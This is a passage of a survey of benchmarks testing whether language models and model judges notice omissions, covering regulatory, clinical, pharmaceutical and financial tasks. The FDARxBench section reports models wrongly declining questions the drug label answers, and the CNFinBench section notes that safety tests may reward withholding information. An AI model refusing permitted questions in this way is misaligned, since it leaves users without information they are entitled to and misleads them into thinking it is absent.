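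Having a second model review the key doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues planted errors in the synonym keys by adding two wrong words or deleting two right ones, then asked models to correct them. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the deleted ones. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 38%, but mostly by adding words freely. It also proposed more than five unsupported additions for each key that had no errors.

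GPT-5.1 looked better at first because it caught 94% of planted additions and 64% of planted deletions on the word lists with exact rules, but it also removed words from 64% of the correct keys and added words to 54% of them. After subtracting those false alarms, it beat indiscriminate editing by 30 points for additions and 9 points for deletions, and the 9 points could be chance. It got these results even though it could see all 15 candidate words and the rule.

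Repeated review of an obligation inventory tends to remove invented duties but leave omissions in place, because a reviewer can spot a missing duty only by thinking of it, which the inventory's author failed to do. Chen and colleagues report a similar pattern in a working system that produced school tests, where the diagnosed errors in answer keys included 316 omissions and 33 wrong inclusions. The ratio is only suggestive, because the automated grader that diagnosed these errors confirmed its own failing verdicts on such items just a quarter of the time.

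### Judges that have to notice a gap

A model judge without an answer key also has difficulty noticing what an answer leaves out. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can notice omissions by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, reached an average F1 of 71.2%, and GPT-4o reached 42.0%.

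Models found insertions much more easily than deletions. When Fu and colleagues added stray lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three models scored close to 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code changes. With deletions, their scores were less than half as high on average. The researchers suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate pieces of text to one another, because a gap contains no text to attend to. Putting a placeholder at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. A real grader can't add placeholders because it doesn't know where the gaps are.

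These scores are old. In June 2026, the leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place at 71.2 and included none of the models released since. Current models would probably do much better at comparing two texts line by line, given how much reasoning helped with the word lists, though in 2025 reasoning raised scores by only 7.9%. It would be more useful to know whether judges notice omissions in ordinary prose, where a fact may appear in different words and there is no original for comparison.

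Fox and colleagues tested this on clinical notes. Some doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and clinics often rely on a model judge to check the draft against the transcript. The researchers built pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. In 293 pairs, the flawed note left out a fact from the transcript, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. They then tried eight judge designs, which varied in what the judge checked, how it answered and how many times it was asked.

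Given both notes of a pair, the judges scored the flawed one lower 79–94% of the time when it had an added or altered fact, counting ties as half. For omissions, the figure was 50–63%, where 50% is chance. No design was usable on single notes, which is how a clinic would use such a judge. Adding an instruction to check whether anything important was missing made the yes-or-no judges flag more notes, but it didn't make them much better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. They flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions and 32% of the complete ones.

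Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked whether the note contained each one. A pipeline of several model calls using this procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single long prompt with the same procedure and more room for reasoning flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Fox and colleagues chose these flagging rules after seeing the results, so the figures may slightly overstate performance. Even the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the omissions. Both methods failed when a fact missing from one section of the note still appeared under another heading.

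The study is limited as evidence about model judges in general because nearly all the judging used one GPT-family model, and the eight basic designs had no reasoning and a tight cap on answer length, to match what companies typically spend. A Gemini model with some reasoning did better on single notes with one design, flagging about 20% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of complete notes. It was still far better at spotting additions than omissions.

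An obligation inventory gives a judge a list of required items in advance, so the judge only has to check whether each one is in the answer. This works only if the list is the right length. Fox and colleagues also tried a crude method that drew about 62 unfiltered facts from each transcript and flagged any note that omitted even one. It flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because sensible doctors don't write everything down.

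### Counting only the obligations that apply

An inventory for regulatory advice can be too long in the same way. If the tablet maker's inventory included a sterility test that applies only to products such as injections, the answer's coverage would drop from 3 out of 5 to 3 out of 6, even though the answer had not changed. A fair score has to count only the duties that apply to the case.

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ContractEval*, do this for written procedures, such as a company's rules for refunds. They first turn the whole procedure into a graph of obligations, with links for those that must come before others. For each user request, they keep only the obligations that the request activates, along with their prerequisites, and drop the branches that don't apply. They then extract the steps that the model's answer or activity log shows it took, and match these to the active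 obligations one by one. Two of their scores correspond closely to coverage and precision:

- Required node recall = active required obligations with a matching step / all active required obligations
- Observed precision = steps that match an active obligation / all steps the model took

Separate scores cover the order of the steps, the choice of branch and general constraints such as privacy. A model that approves a refund before checking eligibility could have full recall and still fail on order.

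To test the method, Singh and colleagues created 1,200 faulty runs by planting single faults, such as a skipped step or two steps in the wrong order, in 200 correct runs through ten procedures. Four model judges that saw only the final answer missed 58% of the faulty runs on average, and judges that also saw the activity log missed 49%. Even with the full graph of active obligations in its prompt, GPT-5.4 judged 157 of the 200 runs with a skipped step to be correct. It gave one overall verdict, whereas ContractEval checks each obligation separately, and separate checking seems to matter more than having the list of obligations. Fox and colleagues similarly found that the list accounted for about a third of their improvement and the separate verdict on each fact for the rest.

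ContractEval found every planted fault when it used human-checked graphs for both the obligations and the model's steps. That shows only that the arithmetic works, because the researchers had planted the faults in those same graphs. A more realistic test kept the human-checked obligations but had a model extract the steps from the text. In that test, ContractEval's detection score was 1.000 with GPT-4o and 0.982 with GPT-5.4, and it named the right kind of fault about nine times in ten. Its mistakes included flagging correct runs because the extractor had added steps that never happened.

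However, the benchmark hardly tests the idea of leaving out inactive duties, because its procedures had 11.4 obligations on average and a typical request activated 10.2 of them. Under regulations such as CGMP, a firm's situation would activate a much smaller share, and deciding which duties apply is a large part of the legal work. If the person or model preparing the test wrongly marks a duty as inactive, the score omits it, just as RePASs omits obligations in passages that were not retrieved.

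### Correct answers with missing grounds

Some omissions don't change the decision. An insurer might rightly reject a claim because the policy doesn't cover the loss. A model might reject the same claim because the customer missed a deadline, without noticing that the insurer had waived it. A test that scores only the decision would mark the model correct, but the same mistake would lead it to wrongly reject a covered claim where the insurer had waived the deadline.

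Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, measure how often this happens. Their tasks give a model the rules and the facts of a case and ask for a decision with reasons. The cases come from policies, contracts, administrative rules and basketball transactions, and six models produced 86,784 responses. For each case, the benchmark stores the conditions that a complete justification has to address and the right judgment on each. A model that sees the conditions but not the right judgments extracts the claims in each response, then a program checks these claims against the stored reference. To count as complete, a response must

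- rely on the right rule for each condition,
- state every required condition and judge it correctly,
- back those judgments with evidence from the case,
- combine them as the rules prescribe, including exceptions, and
- reach the correct decision.

Of the correct answers, 40.2% had an incomplete justification. The rate ranged from 24.8% for the best of the six models, Qwen3.5-27B, to 76.7% for the weakest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Every prompt included the rules, so the models did not need to recall them. Three experts reviewed a sample of the responses and agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time.

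The 40.2% probably overstates the danger. When one failed condition is enough to reject a claim, a model can correctly reject it by citing that condition alone, but the benchmark still requires the others. For a compliance adviser, the stricter standard is often better, because a firm that fixes the one problem it heard about will run into the next. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the check on how a response combined its conditions, the rate fell only to 35.7%. Explicitly telling the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence lowered the rate by only 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points.

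Judges without the stored reference could hardly tell complete justifications from incomplete ones. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on correct answers, and gave the model judges a rubric explaining completeness. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that an evaluator scores a random complete justification above a random incomplete one. The best evaluator reached 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhao and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the benchmark's labels, and it reached 69%. At its usual cut-off, this model caught 34% of the incomplete justifications and wrongly flagged 16% of the complete ones.

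## What do tests in pharmaceuticals show?

Nobody appears to have published a test of what language models know about good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, which include the validation duty that Purolea missed. *Large language models in healthcare quality management*, a review of the wider field, calls the scarcity of peer-reviewed validation studies in pharmaceutical quality management a critical gap. *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) has models turn questions into database queries, which tests programming more than knowledge of a manufacturer's duties.

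Researchers have tested models on other drug-related material, including product labels, one company's compliance documents, a rule on reporting trial results, consent forms and trial protocols. Only some of these test designs could detect a missing duty if applied to manufacturing.

### Questions about a document the model can read

Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) developed *FDARxBench* with FDA staff who assess generic drugs. These assessors compare a generic with the approved original, and much of their work is finding details in long drug labels. The benchmark has 17,223 questions about 700 labels. Of these, 9,888 ask for a fact from one section of a label and 3,400 need information from two sections. The label doesn't answer the other 3,935, so the model should decline to answer them.

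A language model wrote the questions and the reference answers. Three FDA reviewers rated 50 of the questions for relevance, and a GPT model applied the same criteria to the rest. On those 50, the GPT model kept 97% of the questions the reviewers wanted, but the reviewers would have dropped about a quarter of the ones it kept. Under the reviewers' criteria, a question about how food affects the absorption of the painkiller Zorvolex is useful, but one about whether the drug causes cancer in mice is not.

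Ten models answered the questions with no label, with the full label, and with only the passages that contain the answer. A model judge compared each answer with the reference. Each cell in the table gives the figure for one-section questions, then the figure for two-section questions.

| Model | Correct, no label | Correct, full label | Correct, right passages only | Wrongly declined, full label |
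|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2% / 0.3% | 50.0% / 25.6% | 77.7% / 66.8% | 13.3% / 17.9% |
| Qwen-32B | 18.6% / 37.0% | 53.0% / 47.3% | 78.6% / 79.6% | 16.9% / 20.8% |
| Claude Opus | 36.9% / 39.3% | 56.2% / 42.7% | 79.4% / 72.8% | 11.1% / 17.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% / 51.5% | 54.6% / 46.1% | 81.0% / 80.5% | 19.7% / 30.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.2% / 45.2% | 54.1% / 41.7% | 81.7% / 80.6% | 20.7% / 36.6% |
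| Average of all ten | 22.1% / 33.8% | 52.6% / 40.4% | 79.4% / 74.2% | 17.4% / 28.2% |

Models usually answered correctly when given the right passage, but much less often when they had to find it in the whole label. They did worse on longer labels (a correlation of −0.57 between length and accuracy). The citations they had to give matched the right passages only moderately well, with a best F1 of 0.53 on one-section questions and 0.46 on two-section questions.

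Nine of the ten models declined at least 96% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined many that the label does answer. Claude Opus, the tenth, had the fewest wrong refusals but answered 22.6% of the questions it should have declined. For someone who depends on the answer, a wrong refusal works like an omission, because the user is told that the label lacks information it contains. Wrong refusals may also explain the odd result in the table that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did better on two-section questions with no label than with the full one.

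The accuracy figures are probably too low. In a small check against human annotators, the judge rejected a third of the one-section answers that the annotators considered correct. A model wrote each reference answer from a narrow piece of the label. Xiong and colleagues warn that the judge may therefore mark an answer wrong for being more complete than the reference, which would be a problem in a test of omissions.

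FDARxBench could not have detected the missing validation duty because its questions are based on drug labels, which describe how to use a drug but don't set out the manufacturer's obligations. The correct response to an added question about process validation would be to decline to answer.

*RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) uses documents that are closer to the subject. It describes an assistant for compliance staff at the drug company Roche, which searches the company's procedures and other compliance documents and answers from the passages it finds. The test has 967 questions, in English and Chinese, about 139 of these documents. GPT-4 wrote the questions, answers and supporting evidence. Two compliance officers rated a 15% sample from 1 to 5. They gave the evidence 4.25 and the answers 3.87, but only 2.89 for whether the questions reflect real compliance needs.

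The officers rated the test set, but RegGuard's answers were scored automatically. With the best settings, the passages it retrieved supported 92.5% of the statements in its answers. A second score, for how close each answer was in meaning to the source text, reached 0.94 out of 1. An answer that leaves out a required step can still score well on both. For about a fifth of the questions, the search didn't return the right document, and this hardly shows in either score.

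Roche's documents very likely mention process validation, so the test may include a question about it. But GPT-4 wrote each question from a particular passage, so the question would point to the subject. Yang and colleagues compared ways of splitting and ranking documents. Every comparison used retrieval and a GPT-4 model to write the answers, so the results can't show what a model knows unaided.

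*RegDivergence-101* (2026) is unusual because it includes silence as a possible answer. A model judge compares what the FDA and the European Medicines Agency have written on a point and classifies them as agreeing, diverging or silent. The judge therefore has to detect when one agency imposes a duty that the other never mentions, but it is given both texts and the point to compare.

### A reporting duty turned into a program

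The US regulation 42 CFR Part 11 requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, normally within a year of the trial's primary completion date. It covers only trials with some connection to the United States, and excludes phase 1 trials and small feasibility studies of devices. A sponsor can extend the deadline by filing a certification, for example while it seeks approval for the product.

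*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) tested whether a model could turn this rule into a working program. The system it describes, also called PRIME, supervises an AI agent while it checks records. Before any checking starts, a program specifies which evidence would justify each conclusion, and PRIME then blocks conclusions that the recorded evidence doesn't justify. On 480 benchmark tasks built from public records, an agent that had seen the requirements still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% without PRIME and on none with it. But PRIME enforces only what the program specifies, so any requirement missing from the program goes unchecked in every conclusion.

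Qwen2.5-32B wrote the program for the trial-reporting rule, using the relevant sections of the regulation, a list of the registry's data fields and three sample records. The program had to decide whether a trial must report, whether its results are due and whether they were late. Khosravi and Huo compared its conclusions with those of the FDAAA TrialsTracker, an independent public website that classifies trials from the same registry. The best first attempt agreed with the tracker on 42.0% of 600 validation trials. After Khosravi and Huo gave the model 12 cases where the program and the tracker disagreed, the revised version reached 71.0%.

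On 1,999 new trials, the program agreed with the tracker 81.6% of the time. It reached a stronger conclusion than the tracker on 70 trials, such as calling results late when they were not, and 55 of those 70 had a filed certification. The program had left out the extensions, the exclusions for phase 1 and feasibility studies, and the condition about the United States. The model had received the text of all these provisions, so lack of access to the law can't explain the omissions.

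Most of these omissions caused no errors, because the sample contained only trials the tracker already followed. It therefore had no excluded trials for which the program could wrongly require a report. Only the missing extensions could cause errors.

Anthropic's Claude, working as a coding assistant, wrote a second program that did read the certification date. This program agreed with the tracker on 518 of the 526 trials it classified (98.5%). That figure overstates its accuracy, partly because Khosravi and Huo had chosen among several readings of the deadline rules by how well each agreed with the tracker on earlier trials. The figure also excludes 370 trials that the tracker follows but the program set aside as outside the regulation. The tracker may be wrong about some of these, but where it is right, the program wrongly treated the sponsor as having no duty, and the agreement score doesn't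 count that error.

The experiment could not have shown whether a model would overlook a validation duty, because the researchers chose the rule and supplied its text. Its strength is that the answer key comes from thousands of real cases and an independent source. A similar key would be hard to build for process validation, because drug makers keep their validation records in-house, while trial sponsors report to a public registry.

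### Consent forms checked against a list

21 CFR 50.25 lists what researchers must tell people before they join a clinical trial, so consent forms are a natural way to test whether models omit required information. In *InformGen*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini draft four sections of the form for 900 trials, mostly in cancer. They drew 18 rules from FDA's guidance on consent, and GPT-4o judged whether each draft met them. Human annotators also graded the drafts for 100 trials.

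In the baseline condition, the model had passages from the trial's protocol (the document that sets out how the trial will run) and general advice on writing the section. The researchers' InformGen system also gave the model the FDA rules, the hospital's template, and tables of the trial's visits and risks. InformGen's drafts met close to 100% of the rules. The baseline drafts did as well on the study's purpose and duration, which have two simple rules each, but met 82–90% of the five rules on procedures and 73–75% of the nine on risks. On the 100 trials that people also graded, the baseline scored about half as high as InformGen on procedures and risks.

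The baseline often did not identify which procedures were experimental, although the regulation requires this. It also missed some risks, such as loss of privacy.

InformGen's near-perfect score mostly shows that a model can follow a checklist it has been given, since the judge used the same FDA rules. The baseline is more informative about knowledge because nobody told the model which elements the law requires. Its score is close to a measure of whether models mention those elements unprompted, though the models tested are now more than two years old.

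The list's 18 rules cover only the four sections that the models drafted. The longer rule table it comes from adds alternatives, confidentiality and the right to withdraw, but omits three of the eight basic elements in the regulation: the expected benefits, compensation for injury, and whom to contact with questions. A form that omitted all three could score 100%. The list also mixes legal requirements with recommendations. One useful entry warns against listing every possible risk, because a participant may not read an overwhelming form.

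A test like this could have caught Purolea's problem only if its checklist included duties that fall outside the document the user asked for. Everything that 50.25 requires belongs in the consent form, so a checklist for the form also covers the duty to inform. But an AI-written production record could include everything such records must contain while the firm remained in breach.

*Transforming Informed Consent Generation Using Large Language Models* (Shi, Luzuriaga and colleagues, 2025) compared consent forms written by people with text written by the Mistral 8x22B model. The model wrote the key-information section for four studies, following instructions merged from ten institutions' templates. Eight evaluators, two per study, found no significant difference in accuracy and completeness, and the model's scores were equal or slightly higher on every item. With only four studies, the comparison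 could have missed a large difference. The scoring was also lenient about omissions, giving 3 points for a complete item, 2 for an incomplete one, 1 for an absent one and 0 for an incorrect one.

Many other studies of consent documents don't use a list of required elements. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, found ten papers on documents written by models. Some of them rated general qualities such as accuracy, appropriateness and readability, and one of these had no approved document for comparison.

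### Asking which rules apply

Few pharmaceutical tests ask a model to name the relevant rules itself. In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025) gave GPT-4o the protocols of 15 trials and told it to act as an FDA reviewer with 20 years of experience. One prompt asked which regulatory guidelines should govern a review of the trial's statistical plan, without naming any. The obvious answer is E9, a guideline on statistical principles from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which FDA and the European Medicines Agency have adopted.

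GPT-4o named FDA's version of E9 for 12 of the 15 trials and the ICH or European version for the other three, so it found the right guideline every time. This is a good result on an open list question, but the question was easy because E9 is the standard reference and the prompt had already narrowed the subject to statistics.

Shin and colleagues then attached the guidelines and asked GPT-4o to assess each plan against E9. GPT-4o and Grok 3 graded the assessments with a rubric that covered the main outcome, the statistical method, compliance with E9 and clinical interpretation. The researchers judged the output clear and satisfactory, with some weaknesses in contextual accuracy. They had not removed anything from the plans, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o would notice a missing element.

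*Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* contains a purer open list question. The researchers described a study in which 100 dementia patients would undergo a lumbar puncture, and asked ChatGPT what informed consent they needed before starting. ChatGPT gave 14 items, which according to the paper were in line with international ethical principles. This assessment addresses whether the listed items were correct, but not whether any required items were missing.

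The closest thing to a regulatory-affairs exam for language models is the benchmark in Virgolin and Haszprunar (2026), *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, which has 110 open-ended questions about the EU AI Act. For each question, experts wrote a model answer, specific criteria for correctness and a list of expected references. The benchmark compared three off-the-shelf assistants with five built for regulatory work, and the specialized ones were not reliably better. The questions don't cover drug regulation, but the same format, which can detect omissions, would work for drug manufacturing rules.

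### The same question, asked again

Nearly all the scores above come from one answer per question, which is a weakness when testing whether a model mentions something. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, measured how much answers vary. He gave models public FDA documents on blood glucose meters and asked whether they satisfied a given requirement. He sent each of 70 such requests to 14 commercial deployments (seven models, each through two services), five times a day on two days.

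Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their verdict on at least one request. The least stable, GPT-6 Luna through Microsoft's Azure service, changed its verdict on 18 of the 70 requests within a single day. One requirement was that a study include at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. Claude Opus 5.5 judged it satisfied in one run, not satisfied in another, and said it could not determine the answer in the other three. The two conflicting runs relied on different studies in the same document.

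Suzuki measured how consistent the verdicts were but didn't check which were right. He also left human experts to choose the applicable rules, so his setup would never reveal a duty that the experts forgot. His results still matter for the other tests, because a model that mentions validation in three runs out of five would pass or fail a single-run test largely by luck.

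## What do tests in finance show?

Unlike drug manufacturing, financial regulation has several benchmarks of its own. In some, models answer exam questions or define terms. In others, they answer questions that firms have put to regulators or judge whether a case breaks a rule. In a few, they turn the text of a rule into something a computer can check. Most benchmarks specify the rule or subject at issue, so they are better for finding wrong answers than for finding duties that a model would fail to mention.

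### Exams and definitions

The Regulations Challenge, a public competition at the computational linguistics conference COLING 2025, tested models at the end of 2024. *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (Wang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes nine tasks in five areas: basic information retrieval, professional exams, a data standard for financial trades, the licensing of open AI models, and XBRL, the format in which US companies file their accounts. Twenty-five teams registered and six submitted full solutions.

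Only two of the tasks come close to testing legal duties. One has 346 multiple-choice questions from exams for financial analysts and accountants. One question describes a manager who doesn't want an analyst to publish a negative opinion of a company. The other task has 124 questions about regulatory documents, including one on how the Basel III banking rules aim to make markets more stable.

| Task | Llama 3.1-8B | GPT-4o | Mistral Large 2 | Winning team |
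|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, average | 43.3% | 65.7% | 63.3% | 47.0% |
| Accountants' exam on regulation | 40.6% | 71.3% | 64.4% | 47.5% |
| Questions about regulatory documents | 80.8% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 86.1% |
| Giving the right link to a regulation | 43.5% | 20.5% | 58.8% | 23.6% |
| Overall, all nine tasks | 53.6% | 63.6% | 62.5% | 54.8% |

These models are long out of date, and current ones would almost certainly do much better on the exams. But we would learn little about omissions even from a perfect score, because the exams always include the correct answer among the options.

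The questions about documents call for free-text answers, which are scored with FActScore. This metric splits an answer into single claims and reports the share that a source supports. Like precision, it doesn't fall when an answer leaves something out, so GPT-4o's 88.4% means only that the source supported most of what it wrote. Much of the rest of the competition tested vocabulary. Of the 3,562 questions about abbreviations, 3,298 were about stock tickers, although the organizers used only 200 of those.

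### Questions that firms asked their regulators

The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) publish answers to firms' questions about particular provisions of EU law. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 2,138 of these questions. Two open models with 70 billion parameters each, Llama 3.3 and the Swiss model Apertus, answered all of them. The test was closed-book: the prompt named the legal act, topic and provision but didn't include the text of the law. Three models from other developers compared each answer with the regulator's and scored it from 1 to 5.

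| Questions from | Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Staying on topic | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBA | Llama 3.3 | 2.40 | 2.32 | 4.57 | 3.29 |
| EBA | Apertus | 2.13 | 2.12 | 4.38 | 2.89 |
| ESMA | Llama 3.3 | 2.27 | 2.11 | 4.47 | 3.14 |
| ESMA | Apertus | 1.94 | 1.86 | 4.12 | 2.48 |

On the completeness scale, a score of 2 means the answer misses several key points of the official answer, and a 3 means it covers the main point but misses a secondary one. The typical answer therefore left out several points that the regulator had included. Both models stayed on topic, so a reader who didn't know the law would have had little reason to suspect the omissions.

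Accuracy was almost as poor as completeness. Completeness was lower in all four rows, but only by 0.01 to 0.16, while Llama led Apertus by 0.20 to 0.33 on both measures. The two scales define each score differently, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. They also overlap, because an answer that reaches the wrong conclusion usually misses the main point too. Measuring how often correct answers are incomplete would require completeness scores for the accurate answers alone.

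The prompt may also have made the models' answers less complete. It limited them to 400 words and told the models that honest gaps were better than made-up references. The models may have left out some points, as the prompt asked, because they were unsure of the source.

The judges agreed fairly well with one another on completeness (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But a second experiment suggests that completeness scores from model judges can rise without the advice getting much better. Rakhmasari and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on good answers and tested it on 100 new questions. Its completeness score rose by 0.31, to 1.74, but its accuracy score rose by only 0.02, to 1.59. Its answers had grown longer and cited about five sources each, most of them unsupported. When a program compared the citations with those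 in the official answers, the trained model's F1 was 0.181, down from 0.245 before training.

One question shows what this format can and can't detect. When a customer starts certain payments, EU payment law requires strong customer authentication, a check of the payer's identity with at least two separate kinds of proof. A firm asked whether Article 97(1)(b), which contains this duty, applies to paying by invoice when a credit line covers the customer's funds. The regulator said it does. The model trained on good answers wrote 415 words with seven citations, treated the law as not addressing the point, and tentatively concluded that authentication "should be applied". A version trained by another method answered in 24 words that the article applies.

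The short answer is correct, but it only adds "yes" to the question and doesn't mention authentication, so it helps only a payment firm that already knows what the article requires.

### Judging cases under Chinese rules

*CNFinBench* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built mainly around Chinese regulation, tested 22 models on 29 financial tasks. The compliance task has roughly 200 questions, most of them multiple choice. Ding and colleagues rewrote regulators' published answers and policy pages as cases, such as selling a product to an unsuitable customer. Three model judges scored the open answers, and across the whole benchmark such judges agreed well with financial experts (kappa 0.74). The table compares ten of the models' compliance scores with their scores on a separate task, which measures how well they resist harmful requests about financial applications.

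| Model | Compliance | Resisting harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 98.7 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57.2 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0 | 71.8 |
| TouchstoneGPT-7B (trained for finance) | 54.4 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5 | 52.4 | 99.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.2 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4o | 40.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.5 | 74.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 12.8 | 82.3 |
| ICE-INTERN-7B (trained for finance) | 10.0 | 90.8 |

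The median compliance score for all 22 models was about 38 out of 100, which understates their ability. When building the benchmark, Ding and colleagues removed every question that any of several strong models answered correctly in either of two attempts. They also capped answers at 512 tokens (somewhat under 400 English words), which leaves reasoning models little space for intermediate steps and may explain GLM-4.5's low score. The ranking is more informative than the scores, but it could also change with a longer limit.

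The open answers provide the best evidence about omissions. Judges gave the models an average of 3.24 for correct use of terminology and 2.86 for alignment with policy. Ding and colleagues explain the gap using the example of customer identification, where models used terms like KYC ("know your customer") correctly but often wrote vague goals instead of the specific duties in the Anti-Money Laundering Law. In a related task on risk control, models scored 3.86 for professionalism and 3.51 for coverage, and Ding and colleagues report critical omissions there too. The FinRegQA-EU results were similar, with answers that stayed on topic but missed the substance.

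The right-hand column of the table has little to do with knowing the rules. ICE-INTERN-7B got a tenth of the available marks for compliance but resisted harmful requests better than Claude Sonnet 4. A model with little ability to answer questions will rarely give a dangerous answer. Safety tests of this kind may also reward models for withholding information. One of the prompts that Ding and colleagues list as attacks is a polite question about how anti-money-laundering systems generally spot suspicious transactions. In their test it comes in the middle of a manipulative conversation, but a new compliance officer might ask the same thing in good faith.

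### Turning rules into a form that a computer can check

Asking a model to break a rule into its parts tests whether it can identify a duty when given the text. For *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), experts split 361 articles from the rules of the Beijing Stock Exchange into 1,159 single requirements. Each requirement has a subject (who must act), a condition (the trigger, together with any exceptions) and a constraint (what they must or must not do). Models had to do the same, given the text and one worked example. In the table, recall is the share of the experts' parts that a model recovered, and the last column shows how often it found where a requirement begins and ends.

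| Model | Precision | Recall | Correct boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.1% | 68.0% | 49.1% |
| Claude 3.7 | 65.3% | 64.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.2% | 63.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7% | 56.9% | 28.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 48.0% | 45.0% | 23.2% |
| GLM-4-9B, trained on the dataset | 72.1% | 71.3% | 37.5% |

Recall measures the share of the parts that a model recovers. DeepSeek-V3, the best model without extra training, missed 32% of them. Some of these misses may be harmless, because the scoring compares stretches of text and the model may have marked a slightly different stretch. Li and colleagues report only the average over subject, condition and constraint, so we can't tell whether models miss the condition that triggers an obligation more often than the person who has to act.

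Training helped GLM-4-9B a good deal, but it still found fewer requirement boundaries than DeepSeek-V3. A model that runs two requirements together, or cuts one short, can drop a condition even if every word it copies is correct.

Li and colleagues also had models write programs that check whether a company complies. One article forbids a listed company to announce a large bonus share issue if its earnings per share after the issue would be below 0.2 yuan. Another defines "large" as at least five new shares for every ten held. Suppose a company earns 0.25 yuan per share and plans to issue five new shares for every ten. Its earnings would fall to 0.25 × 10 / 15 = 0.167 yuan per share, so it may not announce the plan. In a preliminary trial, one leading model's program used the earnings per share before the issue, so it would have allowed this plan.

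Li and colleagues varied how much help Qwen3-8B received on the 58 hardest programming tasks. When the model got the text of the rule and one worked example, fewer than 1% of its programs passed all the tests. When it got the experts' breakdown of the rule, including links to related requirements such as the definition of a large issue, 34–35% passed. When it also got written reasoning steps, 59–62% passed. A large part of the difficulty for this small model was therefore working out what the rule consisted of.

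In the full pipeline, where a model had to produce the breakdown itself, about 45% of the failures came from that step. Models of this generation shouldn't compile an obligation inventory without expert review. Results on this dataset may overstate their ability, because Li and colleagues removed highly exceptional provisions, which are probably the easiest to overlook.

### A test by a software vendor

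In 2025, EQS, which sells compliance software, published a test of six models. It had designed the test with the Berufsverband der Compliance Manager, a German association of compliance professionals. Radical Compliance's *Study Ranks AI Models on Compliance Tasks* reports that the test had more than 120 tasks in ten categories, including risk assessment and the analysis of regulatory changes. Gemini 2.5 came first with 86.7%, and ChatGPT 5 was a close second.

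The tasks come from corporate compliance departments in general, not just those in finance. EQS also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software for some of the work it tested. The gap between Gemini's 86.7% here and its 59.3 on CNFinBench mostly reflects the choice of questions, since Ding and colleagues kept only hard ones.

The differences between tasks are more useful than the total scores. EQS split the handling of an employee's conflict of interest into five steps. Models made no mistakes on rule-based steps, such as choosing a category for the disclosure, but did much worse at deciding what further information they needed to judge the corruption risk. ChatGPT 5 did better than Gemini at writing content but much worse at gap analysis, which compares what a company does with what it should do. Both weaknesses involve noticing that something is missing, which fits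 the findings on model judges and clinical notes.

### Do public benchmarks test local obligations?

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, July 2026) combines published scores from 452 benchmarks to rank 288 models for different kinds of banking work. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, warns that few public tests cover compliance reasoning and anti-money-laundering tasks, and that the combined scores don't directly measure whether a model complies with the obligations of a particular jurisdiction. A model could rank highly for compliance work and still get a local legal definition wrong.

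This is true of Hudson's own ranking, partly because of how it weights benchmarks. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it separates the best models, how many recent models have a score on it, and how recent those models are. Hudson gives the example of a benchmark that separates the best models very well (0.9) but that few recent models have attempted (0.2 and 0.3). Its weight is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, so it hardly affects the ranking. A benchmark with fewer than three recent models gets no weight, so FinRegQA-EU, whose main comparison covers two models, would have no influence.

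Hudson's complaint would go too far if it were applied to every public finance benchmark. FinRegQA-EU covers individual provisions of EU law, CNFinBench covers Chinese compliance rules, Compliance-to-Code uses the rules of one stock exchange, and the ObliQA questions come from a single regulator in Abu Dhabi. The complaint still holds in a narrower sense, because an Australian bank would learn little about Australian duties from any of these benchmarks, and none of them requires a model to work out which duties a given firm has in a given country.

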